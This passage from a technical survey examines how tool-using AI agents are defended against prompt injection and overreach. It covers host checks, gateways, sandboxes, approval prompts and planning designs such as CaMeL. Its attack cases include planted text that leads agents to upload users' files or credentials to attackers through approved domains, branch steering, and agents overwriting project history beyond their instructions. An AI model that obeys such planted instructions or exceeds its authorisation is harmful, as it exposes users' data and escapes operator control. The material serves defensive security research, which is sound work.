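*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar gap in a commercial product. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its programming tool. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts. His sample was small, and Heaton runs a consultancy that sells advice on such risks, but even a few successes show that the true rate wasn't zero for every attacker. Heaton observes that each of the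 agent's decisions was defensible on its own, and that the harm came from the sequence. A classifier that looks for suspicious instructions would find little in such a case. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found more broadly that attacks adapted to a defence could get past existing protections against prompt injection.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks. Its simulated attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios and get up to 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. This argument is reasonable for a private system such as the office assistant, where a stream of strange emails might alert somebody, but weaker for products that anyone can buy and practise on at home. OpenAI showed how effective practice can be when it had GPT-Red attack an AI-managed vending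 machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### When a low rate is good enough

Text-level defences are still useful. Suppose 100 malicious emails a year reach an assistant and each has a 0.2% chance of success. The operator can expect one successful attack every five years. If the worst the assistant can do is put a meeting in the wrong calendar, there is no good reason to build anything more. If it can pay invoices, one success in five years may be too many. The estimate itself also becomes doubtful, because an assistant with access to money will attract more and better attackers, an effect that a test with a fixed attacker can't capture.

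Some harms can also be prevented only by a system that can read the text. The directory check will let the assistant send the salary list to a colleague who shouldn't have it, because the colleague's address is valid. A rule in code could block every email with an attachment, but deciding whether a particular attachment suits a request requires some understanding of both. The same is true of preventing overreach when there is no attacker, because nobody can list every form of it in advance. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Better training probably does more to prevent overreach than any list of forbidden calls.

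Coded rules also fail. EchoLeak got its data out through a site on Microsoft's approved list, and Claude's web-fetching tool followed links that spelled out a user's name. In both cases the software ran as its developers had written it. A faulty rule can be worse than a good model, because an attack that gets past the rule once will get past it every time, rather than in 0.2% of attempts.

A boundary and a text-level defence differ in what a fix achieves after somebody finds a fault. When Anthropic stopped its fetching tool from following links on pages it had already opened, it closed that route to every attacker, whatever text they write. OpenAI trained its models against a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, which reduced the attack's success rate from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who knows about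 this class of attack still has a reason to keep trying.

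## Where a check can sit between the model and the effect

The model's request to email Alice starts as a few lines of JSON in the host program. On the way to Alice's mailbox, it may pass through a gateway, a tool server and a network. If a tool runs code on the user's computer, an operating-system sandbox may confine that code. A developer can put a check at any of these points, but the information available to the check differs at each one.

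| Place | Information available | What it can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host program | The user's request, the conversation, the signed-in user, all arguments | Any call that the host passes on | Effects that the arguments don't reveal, such as what a script does when it runs |
| Gateway | The tool's name, the arguments, the caller's identity, traffic from many assistants | Banned tools, unapproved recipients, too many calls | Tools that the assistant reaches by another route |
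| Tool server | The arguments, the caller's identity, the data itself | Access to another person's mailbox or orders | A valid call that the user never asked for |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and connections | Files outside a folder, forbidden connections | Misuse of permitted files, and anything a remote server does |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the contents if the proxy can decrypt them | Unapproved destinations | Leaks through an approved destination |

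### The host program

Only the host is guaranteed to have the user's own words. It can compare the recipient with the request, look Alice up in the company directory, and check which private files the assistant has already opened.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls any tool. Because the rules are already set, a file that the agent reads later can't influence them. At each call, the software compares the commands, file paths and network destinations with the rules. It refuses the call if any item is banned, and refers anything the rules don't cover to the user.

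In three test suites of planted text, at least 92.78% of attacks failed without ClawGuard, and all of them failed with it. When the attack was in a tool's description, the average share of failed attacks rose from 62.10% without ClawGuard to 89.50% with it, so about one attack in ten still worked.

A host can check a tool call's arguments, but these don't always show what the call will do. If the assistant can run scripts, the host can read each script but can't in general work out its effect. The host can also act before its own checks begin. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three such flaws in Claude Code, which outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct one, a settings file in a downloaded project made Claude Code run a stranger's command at start-up, before it had asked whether the user trusted the project. Claude Code now waits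 until the user has agreed before it reads such files. Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor evidently has to apply during start-up too.

### A gateway in front of the tools

If several teams in a company build assistants that use the same mail server, some will forget to check recipients. A gateway receives the calls from all their hosts and forwards them to the tool servers, so the company can enforce a rule there once. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that intercepts each call, applies rate limits and an approval step, and scans the response for threats. Every component has to refuse when an error occurs, which extends Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to breakdowns.

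Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required clients to put the request type and the tool's name in the headers, the labelled lines at the top of a web request. Gateways can therefore route and limit calls without reading the body, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol. A gateway can block the email tool using the headers alone, but the recipient's address is in the body. A server can mark an argument for clients to copy into a header, but MCP advises against this for personal data because machines along the way can read headers. A gateway that checks recipients therefore has to read the body too.

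The gateway also has to check that the header and the body agree, as the foundation advises. Otherwise a request could have the search tool's name in its header and the email tool's in its body. The gateway would then approve one call while the server executed another.

The gateway can't determine whether the user asked for an email to Alice unless the host sends the conversation along. It could detect that 40 assistants have suddenly started writing to the same new address, which no single host could. But it protects only the tools behind it, so an assistant that can also run shell commands or use a tool server on the user's own computer can bypass it.

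### The tool server and the user's identity

The tool server has access to the data, so it can check whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it. It first has to establish who the customer is, and it should not get this from the model.

Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes a faulty version of an assistant that searches a user's transactions. The model fills in every argument of the search, including the user's identification number. The host gives the model the correct number, but if the user mentions a different one in the question, the model may use that instead.

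As with the online shop's lookup tool, the consequences depend on whose login the assistant uses. If it uses a single account of its own, a user could try one number after another and read everybody's transactions.

Microsoft fixed this by removing the number from the arguments that the model supplies. The model still chooses the dates and search words, but ordinary code takes the number from the user's authenticated login. Because the model no longer supplies the number, text from the user or a planted file can't change it. Microsoft acknowledged that this prevents only one class of attack, and recommended that the assistant also log in on the user's behalf so that the transaction service can do its own check.

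The Model Context Protocol's current *Security Best Practices* applies the same principle to the identifiers that servers issue for things like shopping baskets. It recommends that a server store each basket under a combination of the basket's identifier and the user's ID, and take the user's ID from the verified login rather than from the client. Someone who guesses another customer's basket identifier then can't access that basket.

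For the login itself, MCP uses access tokens, which are credentials that a separate authorisation service issues, usually after the user agrees. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on, so if the office assistant's mail tool contacts an outside mail provider, it needs a separate token from that provider. Otherwise the provider's records could show the wrong caller, and someone who stole a token for one service could use it at another.

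A server may also list only the tools that the token permits. An assistant with a read-only token would then receive no definition of the email tool.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the host are meant to take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. A token shows only on whose behalf a call is made, so the mail server can use it to identify the sender but not the recipient.

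### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox can block some script actions that the host's checks miss. It has no access to the user's request, but the operating system applies its limits to whatever the code does, however the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this kind of isolation for shell commands in Claude Code. By default, the commands can read files but write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access.

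Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses a folder to share with it, and their credentials stay outside. Anthropic chose stronger isolation here because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The shared folder can still contain a link to a file elsewhere, so the software has to find where the link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

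Anthropic later moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. The servers now run like any other installed software, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what a bad call to one of them can do. Isolation also makes monitoring harder for the company's defenders, who have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards because their monitoring software can't look inside the virtual machine.

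In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A defence that compares actions with the user's instructions would not have caught the theft, because the user had supplied the instructions. Either a sandbox that hid the credentials or a block on outgoing connections would have stopped it.

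Blocks on outgoing connections usually have exceptions, since most useful software has to connect to something. A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through, compares each destination with a list of approved ones. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outsider reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's own key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

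Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available there. Its new proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine and lets through only requests with the session token issued to that machine. The check had to go there because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

The list can also go out of date. O'Reilly describes a flaw called ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, which researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Text in a sales enquiry form made the agent send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's approved list. The researchers had bought the domain for about five dollars after its registration expired.

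Tighter lists would have prevented ForcedLeak, but they can't protect the quarterly report, because the assistant has to read the report and reach the mail server whoever the recipient is. A sandbox that hid the file, or a proxy that blocked the mail server, would stop both the copy to the stranger and the one to Alice. To distinguish them, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and examine the recipient, performing the same check as the gateway with less information.

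### What a person has to approve

The user is a natural last check because they know who should get the report, but they can only judge what is on the screen. For this email, the screen should show the full address (not just the name "Alice"), the text, the attachment, and the account that will send it. MCP recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent leaks.

The host should produce this display from the arguments, not from the model's description of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the model's own explanations because a persuasive one might lead it to make a bad decision. Such explanations could presumably persuade people in the same way.

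Approval also has to apply to the exact call that the host executes. If the user approves the email to Alice and the host then has the model generate the request again, the new version might have a different recipient. The host should store the approved arguments, execute those, and let the approval expire after one use. It should also keep a copy of the attachment, because someone could edit the file before the email is sent. MCP's security guidance warns of a similar gap with web addresses, where a domain can point to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

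Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers relied on a mismatch between the permission prompt and the actual call. The researchers changed only the text of one prompt, so a tester who approved the dangerous command on the screen never ran it. An attacker would want to show a harmless prompt for a dangerous call.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic has published more about how people handle these prompts than anyone else cited here, nearly all of it from Claude Code. The approval rate was roughly 93% in its article on containment and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve, though they may reject a plan simply because they dislike it.

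The tester study is better evidence because every participant faced a dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% refused it, but the refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and only about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had refused six of the 116 that it let through. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode misses therefore seem to be harder for people to catch as well. Using both checks would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

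According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A company that relies on approval may therefore have a documented check that its users rarely perform.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a user who would have faced 100 prompts in a session would face 16, well below the number at which testers refused least. The remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention, because the sandbox already limits the damage from routine commands.

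In Anthropic's auto mode, a software classifier approves most tool calls. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it as the default for most of its Claude apps. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

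In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it took a request to clean up some proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history, or one approval as covering a later, similar action. An approval tied to one exact call can't cover any other call. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

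Companies can also ask for approval at the gateway. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes a TrueFoundry product that holds a call there until somebody approves it. This works with any host that sends its calls through the gateway. But the approver may be an administrator who has never seen the conversation and would find nothing odd about a quarterly report going to an outside accountant.

### Who has to enforce the rules

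OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, tells developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to put authorisation in the systems behind the model "rather than relying on an LLM". It also tells them to check every request against policy and to carry out each action with the user's rights. It lists rate limits and logs separately, as measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it.

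OWASP gives the example of a mailbox assistant that is meant only to summarise incoming mail, but a planted instruction makes it forward private messages. OWASP suggests giving the assistant a tool that can only read mail, giving it a login that can only read mail, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. The office assistant has to send the report, so its developer can use only the last of these.

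Excessive agency ranked sixth on OWASP's list in 2025 and third in the edition that OWASP (2026) announced in September. That edition was the first to weigh expert views against a large body of incident data.

Like OWASP, Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, published on Android Developers, says that any service a model can call should authenticate, authorise and validate every request itself. Anthropic refers developers to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act under the user's.

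Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for security policy and consent. The specification's overview adds that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page makes "must" binding only when it is in capitals, and here it is in lower case.

The capitalised requirements apply to servers, which must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, but they don't have to. The strictest obligations therefore fall on the server, which has the least information about what the user wanted. They are also hard to meet in full. A server must control access, but authorisation is optional, and without it the server cannot reliably tell one caller from another.

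### Whether the boundary belongs in the tool layer

O'Reilly's article argues that the breach occurs when the agent acts, not when the instruction is injected, so ordinary code outside the model should check each action, whatever led the model to propose it. In its example, a purchasing agent may pay only approved suppliers, up to $50,000, and needs a person's consent above $10,000. If a planted instruction leads the agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the code blocks the payment.

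The check works because the amount is a separate field in a structured request. If the agent asked for the payment in ordinary prose, some program, probably another language model, would have to interpret the sentence. The article also recommends that the code compare the amount with the company's own records instead of trusting a figure from an email.

The same rules would let through a fake $9,000 invoice from an approved supplier unless the records revealed it. The code can check that the payment is within the agent's limits, but it needs the user's request to check whether anyone at the company wanted to make it. In most systems, only the host has that request.

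A company often can't rely on a check in the host, because it doesn't control the host. Its employees may use assistants from several vendors, on their own computers, with the prompts switched off. The tool server also has to handle buggy hosts and callers that are not assistants. If the shop's order service trusted every host to send the right customer number, one careless developer could expose all 200,000 customers.

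Relying on the server is also risky for the host. A remote tool can change after the user has approved it, as Anthropic points out, while a developer can pin the version of a local one. A malicious mail server could accept the approved email to Alice and send a copy to someone else, and no check on the call's arguments would reveal the copy.

For the quarterly report, the mail server can verify that the request comes from the user's account and refuse to send from anyone else's. The host has to establish that the user wanted Alice to have the report. It could then send the server a signed record of the approved recipient, and the server could refuse every other address. The signature would prove that the record came from the host, but the server would still have to trust the host about what the user had approved.

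## Designs that fix the possible actions before untrusted text is read

When a host checks the email to Alice, the model has already read the quarterly report and may be following an instruction that somebody planted in it. Before the assistant opens the file, a developer can also fix which actions it can take. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, since a link in a reply can carry private data out.

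These designs limit what a misled model can do, so they don't need a model that resists injection. They are built on the assumption that text-level defences will sometimes fail.

The strictest of these designs is the action selector, in which the model translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or refer the customer to the page for changing a password. Text planted in an order can't influence the model, because the order goes straight to the customer. The customer's own message still selects the action, so someone tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt could trigger any of the predefined actions, and each one has to be safe to run. The office assistant could open the quarterly report under this design but couldn't summarise it, because the model would never receive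 the text.

### Sending today's schedule to the boss

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read results only after it has committed to a list of calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox and calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The model first plans one call to read today's calendar and another to send an email to John's address, with the body left blank. The host then runs those two calls and no others.

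A stranger could send the user a meeting invitation with an instruction planted in its description. The instruction can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already contains the calls to read the calendar and send the email, along with John's address. But the model writes the body of the email after reading the calendar, so the stranger can influence every word of it. John might receive a false schedule, or a request in the user's name to approve a payment.

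The plan therefore lets the user control which actions occur, but not their content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this control over actions as a form of control-flow integrity, a term from software security for keeping a program on paths fixed in advance. Protecting the values passed along those paths is a separate problem, known as data-flow security.

The recipient is safe in this example only because the user named him. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday. The assistant has to identify those people from the mailbox, so the recipients now also depend on untrusted text, and planted text could add one. General tools create a similar risk. An agent that tidies files might commit to using only a search command and a move command, but a planted line could still get it to search for sensitive files and move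 them to a public network drive. A plan that fixes the arguments as well as the tools gives the attacker much less control.

### Keeping the text away from the planner

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. Each copy has no tools and can only answer yes or no when asked whether its file is an invoice. A second step emails the files marked yes. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can get that file sent, as they could with a convincing fake invoice, but they can't affect the verdict on any other file or choose who receives the email. This protection depends on the narrow answer format. If each copy wrote a free-form summary for another model to read, the summary could pass a planted instruction to that model.

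The paper treats map-reduce as a special case of the dual-model pattern, which it credits to Willison. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a privileged model, which has the tools and never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes values between them by reference. If the user wants to reply to an address given in a supplier's letter, the system works like this:

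1. The privileged model requests the address from the quarantined model.
2. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns an address, which the controller stores under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model requests an email to $VAR1.
4. The controller replaces the name with the stored address and sends the email.

The privileged model chooses the actions but handles only the name of the stored value, so it never reads any instructions the value contains. But an instruction planted in the untrusted text can still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address, and the controller will then send the email there.

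Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and any later feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also persuade the user to copy private data out by hand.

Code-then-execute extends this separation by having the model write a short program, which can contain conditions and loops as well as calls to tools and to quarantined models. For the boss's schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John. Planted text can still alter the body of the email, as it can under a simple plan.

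The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It also tracks where each value came from and checks the values before each call. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. According to Willison, this addresses a flaw in his original design. Such checks could stop the email to the stranger's address, but they can't establish that the schedule John receives is true.

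Context minimisation guards against instructions in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query. The host then deletes the message, so the instruction is no longer in the model's input when it writes the quote. The customer can still influence the query, and any text planted in the database results would still reach the model.

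### When the next step depends on what the assistant finds

*Trident* (2026) gives an example that no fixed plan can handle well. A manager called Jane has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests about a staff event. The user asks the assistant to do whatever the email asks and to pay from the team account. Nobody can list the necessary calls without reading the email, so the planning model has to read it to finish the job, and it then also reads any line an attacker has planted about new bank details.

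Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. AgentDojo, the main test suite of the time, gave little reason to doubt them, because it rarely tests this weakness of fixing actions in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring planning during the task. *Trident* uses a broader definition and counts 20.

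Plans also fail for harmless reasons, such as missing software packages and outdated interfaces, as Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. They add that an agent debugging a program can't know beforehand which files it will need to open.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches into its program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Here, the planner never sees the screen and writes the complete program in advance. The programs include checks, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and a branch for each answer. They averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the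 planned steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

An attacker can also influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, the agent clicked a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The plan already included clicking any cookie notice, so the attacker didn't need to add anything to it. As defenses, the researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each choice, but attacks got past both.

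### What planning in advance costs

Three evaluations from 2026 measured how many tasks CaMeL completes when nobody is attacking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues) used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent hands parts of an industrial maintenance task to four specialised agents. *Trident* used AgentDojo and its own benchmark, ReplanInject, in which outside content determines part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. The third evaluation used AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require planning during the task.

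| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | *Trident* |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | *Trident* |
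| ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 7.4% | *Trident* |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

The zero follows from how Li and colleagues built AgentDyn. It confirms that a fixed plan can't handle such tasks, but doesn't measure how often real users ask for them.

The 7.4% on ReplanInject also needs care, because *Trident* introduced the tasks and promoted a rival system. *Trident* also reports why CaMeL failed. CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, including runs with and without attacks. In 574 runs, its data rules refused a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted text, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. The immediate obstacle in nearly half the runs was therefore the protection of content rather than the fixed list of actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the data rules off, which may be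 one reason their losses are smaller.

In tests, fixing the actions in advance tended to lower scores less for better models, though the trend was uneven. GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points on AssetOpsBench, which could be due to chance with only 112 tasks, but Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the much older GPT-4.1. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. A stronger model can plan for more possibilities, but it still has to plan without the contents of emails it hasn't read.

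Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance on computer use tasks. That figure counts a task as done if any of five independent plans succeeded, so a user would need some way to pick the right plan. With a single plan, the design retained 28%.

How much protection CaMeL adds depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran its standard attacks. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the average attack success rate over five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and CaMeL cut the share of ordinary tasks that model completed from 86.6% to 73.2%. CaMeL's only benefit for GPT-5.5 is protection from attacks that the test didn't include.

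The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one case, the coordinating agent copied website text containing a planted instruction into its request to the agent that handled Slack messages. The Slack agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a message to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, in general, securing each agent separately doesn't secure the whole system. Their remedy sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. With this change, no attack succeeded, but GPT-4.1's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell further, from 38.1% to 24.7%.

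### Whether a general-purpose agent can offer a guarantee

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while both agents and defences rely on current language models. They advised developers to build agents for particular applications and to combine several design patterns. Later work challenges this view, but each challenge holds only under certain conditions.

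Foerster and colleagues guarantee that planted text can't add a step to the plan of an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs. But the guarantee offers less protection when the tool is a mouse click. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

The system in *Trident* lets the planner revise its plan after each new piece of information, and limits how much outsiders can influence those revisions. The planner never reads raw untrusted text. Instead, it sends a quarantined model questions that have a fixed number of possible answers. An ordinary program counts each answer against a limit measured in bits, where an answer with n possible values uses log₂ n bits. For the caterer's email, checking whether there is an invoice uses 1 bit, and identifying which of three known suppliers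 sent it uses about 1.58. These two answers have six possible combinations, so text planted in the email can use them to lead the planner to at most six different courses of action. The amount and any account number stay hidden from the planner, as in the dual-model pattern.

The system has a second budget for signals such as a refused call, which an attacker can also cause. With β bits for answers and σ bits for these signals, and everything outside the attacker's control held constant:

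courses of action an attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β + σ)

This bound has a computer-checked proof. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the course of action at all, just as with a completely fixed plan. A larger budget allows more flexibility but weakens the guarantee.

In practice, the weakening is severe. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. With 24 bits, nearly 17 million courses of action are possible, and the bound doesn't establish that any of them is harmless. The researchers also set the budgets too high to take effect during the tests. They attribute the protection they measured to the sealed text, the rules on permitted calls, and users who reviewed requests.

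With those protections, the system completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded as long as the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. Real users would fall somewhere between, and the behaviour of Anthropic's testers suggests that many would be closer to approving everything. On the 18 tasks where the content determined which actions to take, the system completed only 22% to 41% under attack.

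Xiang and colleagues accept that an agent for open-ended work will need a model to make some security decisions. They would show that model only short, structured descriptions of a proposed change, never raw text from outside, and would leave ambiguous cases to a person. This design gives up a complete guarantee, but it gives an attacker far less opportunity to manipulate the model.

Attack success seems to depend more on how much the user's request leaves open than on how general the agent is. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports attack success rates for AgentDyn tasks under a range of defences and attacks. When the request fully specified the task, the rate was at most 15.3% for shopping and 25.4% for work on GitHub. When the request left the actions open, the rate reached 77.8% in both. Daily-life tasks showed no such pattern, apparently because the agent took similar steps and met similar amounts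 of planted text however the request was worded.

The 2025 view therefore looks too pessimistic about general-purpose agents, but sound for requests that let someone else's text determine the action. An assistant with many tools can still fix its plan in advance when the user asks it to send Alice the quarterly report. *Trident* concedes that when the user writes "do what Alice asks in her last email", no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote. The assistant could have a quarantined model summarise Alice's email for the user, who can then specify which actions to take.

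## Checking each proposed call against what was authorised

A plan fixed in advance fails when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. A developer can instead let the assistant read freely and choose each step as it goes, and have a program compare every proposed call with what the user permitted before the call reaches the tool. Planted text can still mislead the model, but the resulting call should fail the comparison.

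Researchers published many such systems in 2026. Most follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, the software turns the user's request and the operator's rules into a record of what they permit.
2. The software intercepts the calls that the model proposes.
3. It compares the tool, the arguments and their provenance (the record of where each value came from) with that permission.
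4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. After a refusal, the model usually receives the reason and can try another way.

*Agentao* (2026) describes software that gives one of these three answers for each call. It also separates registering a tool, which makes the tool available to the model, from authorising a particular use of it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, describes the tool call as the point where two records have to be brought together. One traces authority from the user, through the company that runs the assistant, to the tool. The other traces the content that shaped the call, such as files and emails. A check that used only the first record would allow the copy to the stranger, because the assistant holds the user's valid login. A check that used only the second would find outside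 influence in the email to Alice as well, since the file name came from a search. Wang and Li (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, build both records as graphs and compare them. They derive the graph of permissions from the user's request alone, in a context that no outside text can reach.

Text can also include a claim that an action is permitted. In a test from *AGATE* (2026), an agent was told to refund two orders if a standing authorisation existed, and otherwise to ask for confirmation. An attacker could easily plant a forged record of such an authorisation, but text describing an approval does not give the agent permission. The software denied the refund call when the operator had declared no permissions.

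### Why the check has to reach each argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence the recipient. A check that judges the call as a whole can either refuse it because the page influenced it, which prevents the task from being completed, or allow it with whatever recipient the page suggests.

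Their system, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role. A recipient is a target and the body of a message is content. Other roles include commands and credentials. Web text may fill a content argument but not a target. Every value carries a list of its sources and a level of trust, and when the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and the lower level:

trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

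If the agent copies a stranger's address from a web page into a note, and later from the note into an email, PACT still treats the address as web text. In a controlled test, switching off this tracking across steps reduced the share of attacks that PACT stopped from 100% to 80%.

With correct labels, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. In practice it has to infer the labels, because a language model rewrites text instead of copying it along a traceable path. PACT looks for matching values, applies rules of thumb, and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time. In AgentDojo, the three strongest models completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of ordinary tasks with PACT, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence. Applying the rule takes well under a millisecond, so almost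 all the difficulty is in getting the labels right.

### Four systems and what they trust

ClawGuard (Zhao and colleagues), SARA (*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*) and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) all start from the user's request. *ToolFence* combines fixed rules with a judging model. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) relies on rules that a developer writes in advance.

| System | Where the permission comes from | What has to be trustworthy | Where a language model still judges |
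|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | Task rules that the agent's own model drafts and the user can edit, plus the operator's fixed rules | The user's review and the fixed rules | Drafting the task rules and inspecting new skills |
| SARA | A contract that a model derives from the request | The request, the tool definitions and SARA's own software | Drafting the contract, finding requests for action in tool results, and reviewing calls |
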